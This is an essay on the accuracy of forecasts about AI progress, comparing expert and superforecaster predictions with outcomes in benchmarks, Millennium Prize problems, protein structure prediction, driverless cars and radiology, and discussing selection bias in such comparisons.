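In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by the time of the first scoring, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes. Four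 of those concerned how well AI would do on a test:

| Test | Content | Specialists' probability for the actual outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard, which AI reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

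AI did better than expected on all four. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% gets 0.84, about as bad as the score for Dueben's "Unlikely…" on its harshest reading. However, all four results depended on rapid progress in language models, so they count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

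Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have been useless for the AI tests. Taking the median of all the forecasts made them much more accurate, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

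### The Millennium problems

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed specialists every month since 2025. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). One early question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

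LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts conducted in August and September 2025. Their median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents did the work under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and the proof passed a computer check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician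 Levent Alpöge released a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's model Claude.

Other forecasters had considered the same problems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* covers a solution by anyone, and *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) covers AI working alone. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a later LEAP forecast. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the Metaculus forecast date for the Riemann hypothesis as it stood just before the proof.

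| Event | Forecasters and date | Forecast | First proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anybody solves another Millennium problem before 2028 | 182 on Metaculus, January 2025 | 58% | September 2026 |
| AI solves one or helps substantially | 277 LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | September 2026 |
| AI solves one alone and a journal publishes the proof | 17 on Metaculus, June 2026 | Median December 2035 | September 2026, with human direction |
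| A further Millennium problem falls by the end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 10% | November 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, November 2026 | About 2035 | November 2026 |

The first row is the best forecast in the table, but it doesn't mention AI. In November 2025 a separate Metaculus question from isinlor (2020), *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, stood at 38%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 22% that AI would solve one before 2028, roughly twice the LEAP figure. (This assumes that the date and the solver are independent, and the two forecasts are ten months apart.)

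LEAP's experts also had a reason unrelated to AI to give low probabilities. The Clay Institute recognizes a solution only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. The Clay Institute can't recognize OpenAI's proof before September 2028, so his 2% will probably earn an excellent score even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Recognition of the only earlier solution took seven years, so even the 2030 question could resolve "no".

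The experts' reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Those with low forecasts said that the problems required "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or "entirely new architectures", much as Schultz and colleagues had said of weather forecasting. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Those with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad result and to a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The first solution came from a different company 20 months after his statement, and it was for the problem that the press had linked to his remark.

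The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were further off. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the site's forecast of 2035, though still well after 2026. After the proof, the odds on betting markets that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction. Bettors can't have based their odds on much knowledge of P versus NP if news about a different problem moved them so far.

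Some mathematicians still doubt that such proofs are the right test. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, called the prediction irresponsible, mainly because proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois explained why, and his explanation transformed algebra. Klainerman wrote before the Riemann proof, which does not settle the matter because, according to Williams, it is still too long and rough for mathematicians to tell how many new ideas it contains.

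### Short-range forecasts and forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters do better when they predict scores on a familiar test a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

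Even short-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their median forecast as 3.4 hours. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected in eight months had happened in 18 days.

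An earlier evaluation published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance in a tournament on AI progress. But many of the tournament's questions were poor measures of capability, such as those about the number of new papers in a subfield.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made numerical predictions about AI progress from 2025 to 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked the first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, progress predicted to take 12 months would take about 16 to 18.

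Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups, and his own, against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts came somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon. His rule of thumb is that what company heads promise within six months takes six to 18 months. Hassabis's remark is consistent with this rule, because the first solution took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as he had said. This evidence suggests that the people building the systems had useful information that outsiders dismissed as advertising.

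### Surveys of AI researchers

The large surveys mostly ask about AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, so nobody can grade the answers yet. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 170 researchers in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds of this by the 2040s. A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues drew 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a smaller survey from 2024, in which 63% of respondents expected artificial general intelligence within 20 years.

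The 2023 survey also included a question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2116. That is 69 years after the date for tasks, though the two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks and both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would adopt. Because the answers depend so much on wording, they are a weak guide to either date.

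If forecasters made full use of what they knew, they would revise their estimates to be later about as often as earlier. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey a year before, which suggests that the old date was too late. Forecasts in LEAP have moved less. When experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast of AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, 15% raised it by more than one level on a ten-level scale, 11% lowered it by that much, and the rest changed it by one level at most. In spring 2026 the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was still 2050.

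### Protein structure prediction

The closest parallel to weather forecasting is protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict that shape from the chain's sequence. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. The organizers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so entrants cannot tune their methods to the answers, as developers could in most tests of weather networks.

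The main score is the average of four percentages:

$$\mathrm{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the share of the chain's amino acids that the prediction places within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position. If the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84. A prediction that scores around 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

In CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, the best method's typical score on the hardest proteins was around 40 or lower for about a decade up to 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 with a neural network called AlphaFold and scored just under 60. In 2020 a redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall. A straight line through the 2016 and 2018 results would have reached about 78 in 2020, so simple extrapolation could have predicted most of the jump two years ahead. In weather,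 the same kind of extrapolation gave dates ranging from December 2020 to never. There seems to be no collection of dated expert predictions about CASP from before 2018, so the results can't be compared with what experts expected.

As in weather, public institutions had already collected the training data for other reasons. Laboratories had spent decades adding about 170,000 measured protein structures to a free database. Adoption was faster than in weather. DeepMind released its program and a large set of predicted structures in July 2021, eight months after the contest. Biologists could use them immediately because a wrong prediction usually just delays one laboratory, and nobody had to guarantee a service.

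### Driverless cars and radiologists

Predictions about driverless cars, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

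Part of the difficulty is measuring progress. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company needs enough miles $n$ without a death that a car with the human death rate $r$ would be unlikely to match the record by luck:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

With $r$ at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to about 250 million miles, and a major software change may require a new test. ECMWF could test a weather network on a year of forecasts for less than $8. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, but companies and regulators have to agree on which ones to count.

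LEAP's question about driving concerns use, and the forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3% of trips, and Mayland's was 2.2%. The share was 0.27% in 2024, so it would have to triple every year to reach the experts' figure and double every year to reach Mayland's (0.27 × 2³ ≈ 2.2). Mayland, who compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, thought the other experts had given too little weight to manufacturing and to regulations that differ from city to city.

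Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known mistaken forecast about AI in medicine. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. If "completely obvious" means a 95% probability, the five-year forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad.

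Hinton's statement combined a forecast about reading images with advice that depended on what hospitals would do. Suppose there had been an 80% chance that networks would read most scans better than radiologists by 2026, and a 20% chance that hospitals would then need far fewer radiologists (both figures are invented). The advice would have been right only if both happened, a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Radiologists also decide which scans to take, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors, and somebody has to accept liability for a missed tumour. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing.

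Capability and adoption therefore need separate forecasts. The delay between them was 27 months for ECMWF's first operational network, and it can be much longer where regulators require human trials. LEAP's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for only 1.6% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027 and 5% in 2030. Some pointed out that approval usually takes more than ten years and that no such drug seemed to have started the last phase of trials. Even a perfect forecast of AI's ability to design drugs would not have changed the 2027 figure much.

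In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that forecasts of AI capability have been much more accurate than those about its politics, economics and culture. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The essay correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. One forecaster's essay is weak evidence for a general rule, though the driving and radiology forecasts fit the same pattern.

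### Conditions in the five fields

| Condition | Weather | Mathematics | Protein structure | Driving | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed score | Yes, checked daily | Yes, a computer can check a proof | Yes, in a blind contest every two years | No, and serious crashes are rare | For single diagnoses, not for the whole job |
| Ready training data | About 40 years of ERA5 | Published mathematics, plus practice problems with checkable answers | About 170,000 public structures | Companies record their own | Hospitals hold scans privately, and doctors must label them |
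| Cost of one trial | $370 for Keisler's training run | From tens of dollars to millions | A few weeks on a large set of processors | Fleets of cars and millions of miles | Cheap on old scans, slow and costly with patients |
| Pace of the established method | One day per decade | One Millennium problem in 25 years | Little gain on the hardest proteins before 2018 | Human drivers improve slowly | Human readers improve slowly |
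| Outside entrants | NVIDIA, Huawei, Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepMind | Google, Tesla | Technology companies and start-ups |
| Main error in forecasts | Too slow | Too slow | No dated forecasts | Too fast | Too fast |

Technology companies entered all five fields, and the established method improved slowly in all of them, so neither condition can explain why forecasts erred in opposite directions. The agreed score, the training data and the cost of a trial distinguish the fields better, but these three tend to vary together, and five cases are too few to show which matters most.

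The results in mathematics suggest that cheap trials are not essential. Klainerman estimates that OpenAI spent many millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes. AI also had no archive of solutions to unsolved problems to learn from. One of LEAP's sceptics thought this would hold AI back, because training needs problems whose answers a program can reward, and nobody had yet trained a model this way to surpass human experts. Automatic scoring may have made up for both the expensive trials and the missing archive.

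The row on errors compares unlike things. The forecasts about mathematics were about capability, while those about driving and radiology were partly about use.

### Was weather chosen because AI won?

An obvious objection to drawing lessons from the weather case is that people study it because the networks succeeded. Suppose specialists in 50 fields each give a 10% chance that AI will overtake their usual method within five years, and these odds are exactly right. AI will then overtake the usual method in about five fields. Anyone who looks only at those five will find specialists who called the event unlikely and then saw it happen, even though the odds were right across all 50 fields. The weather case can show how a jump happened and which arguments against it failed, but it can't show that specialists in general are too cautious.

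Selection can also make AI seem to fall short of predictions more often than it does. AI Forecast Ledger grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by September 2026 only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a low success rate is no surprise.

The mathematical results have the same problem as the weather results. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. One remedy is to choose the problems before the AI systems attempt them. In a project called First Proof, independent assessors gave AI systems ten new research problems, and at least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of them, for tens to hundreds of dollars each. Selective reporting is also less of a concern for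 the Riemann hypothesis than for most results, because people had named it as a test of advanced AI long before anyone solved it.

A fair sample of fields would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. It could include every field in which a public body regularly scored an established method in 2018. That would cover weather and protein structures, but also earthquake forecasting, seasonal climate prediction and economic forecasting. The sample would also need fields without an agreed score, with a panel to judge the results, because leaving them out would favour the conditions under which AI seems to do best. Several specialists in each field would give a probability and a deadline. Fields where nobody tried, or where a team failed and published nothing, would stay in the sample.

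If specialists in 50 fields each gave a 10% chance of a jump in AI capability in their field, and those odds were right, about five fields would see one. If the fields were also independent, ten or more would see a jump only about 2% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that the specialists were too cautious. Real fields are not independent, because better chips and methods help them all, so a convincing result would need more jumps or a longer period.

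The 2022 tournament comes closest to such a sample, because its organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Its results suggest that forecasters underestimated AI, but the results on climate questions are evidence against a general bias towards caution. Most of its AI questions were about language and mathematics, where automatic scoring is easy. LEAP covers more kinds of outcome, including driving, drugs and electricity use, and many of its questions have deadlines in 2027 and 2030.
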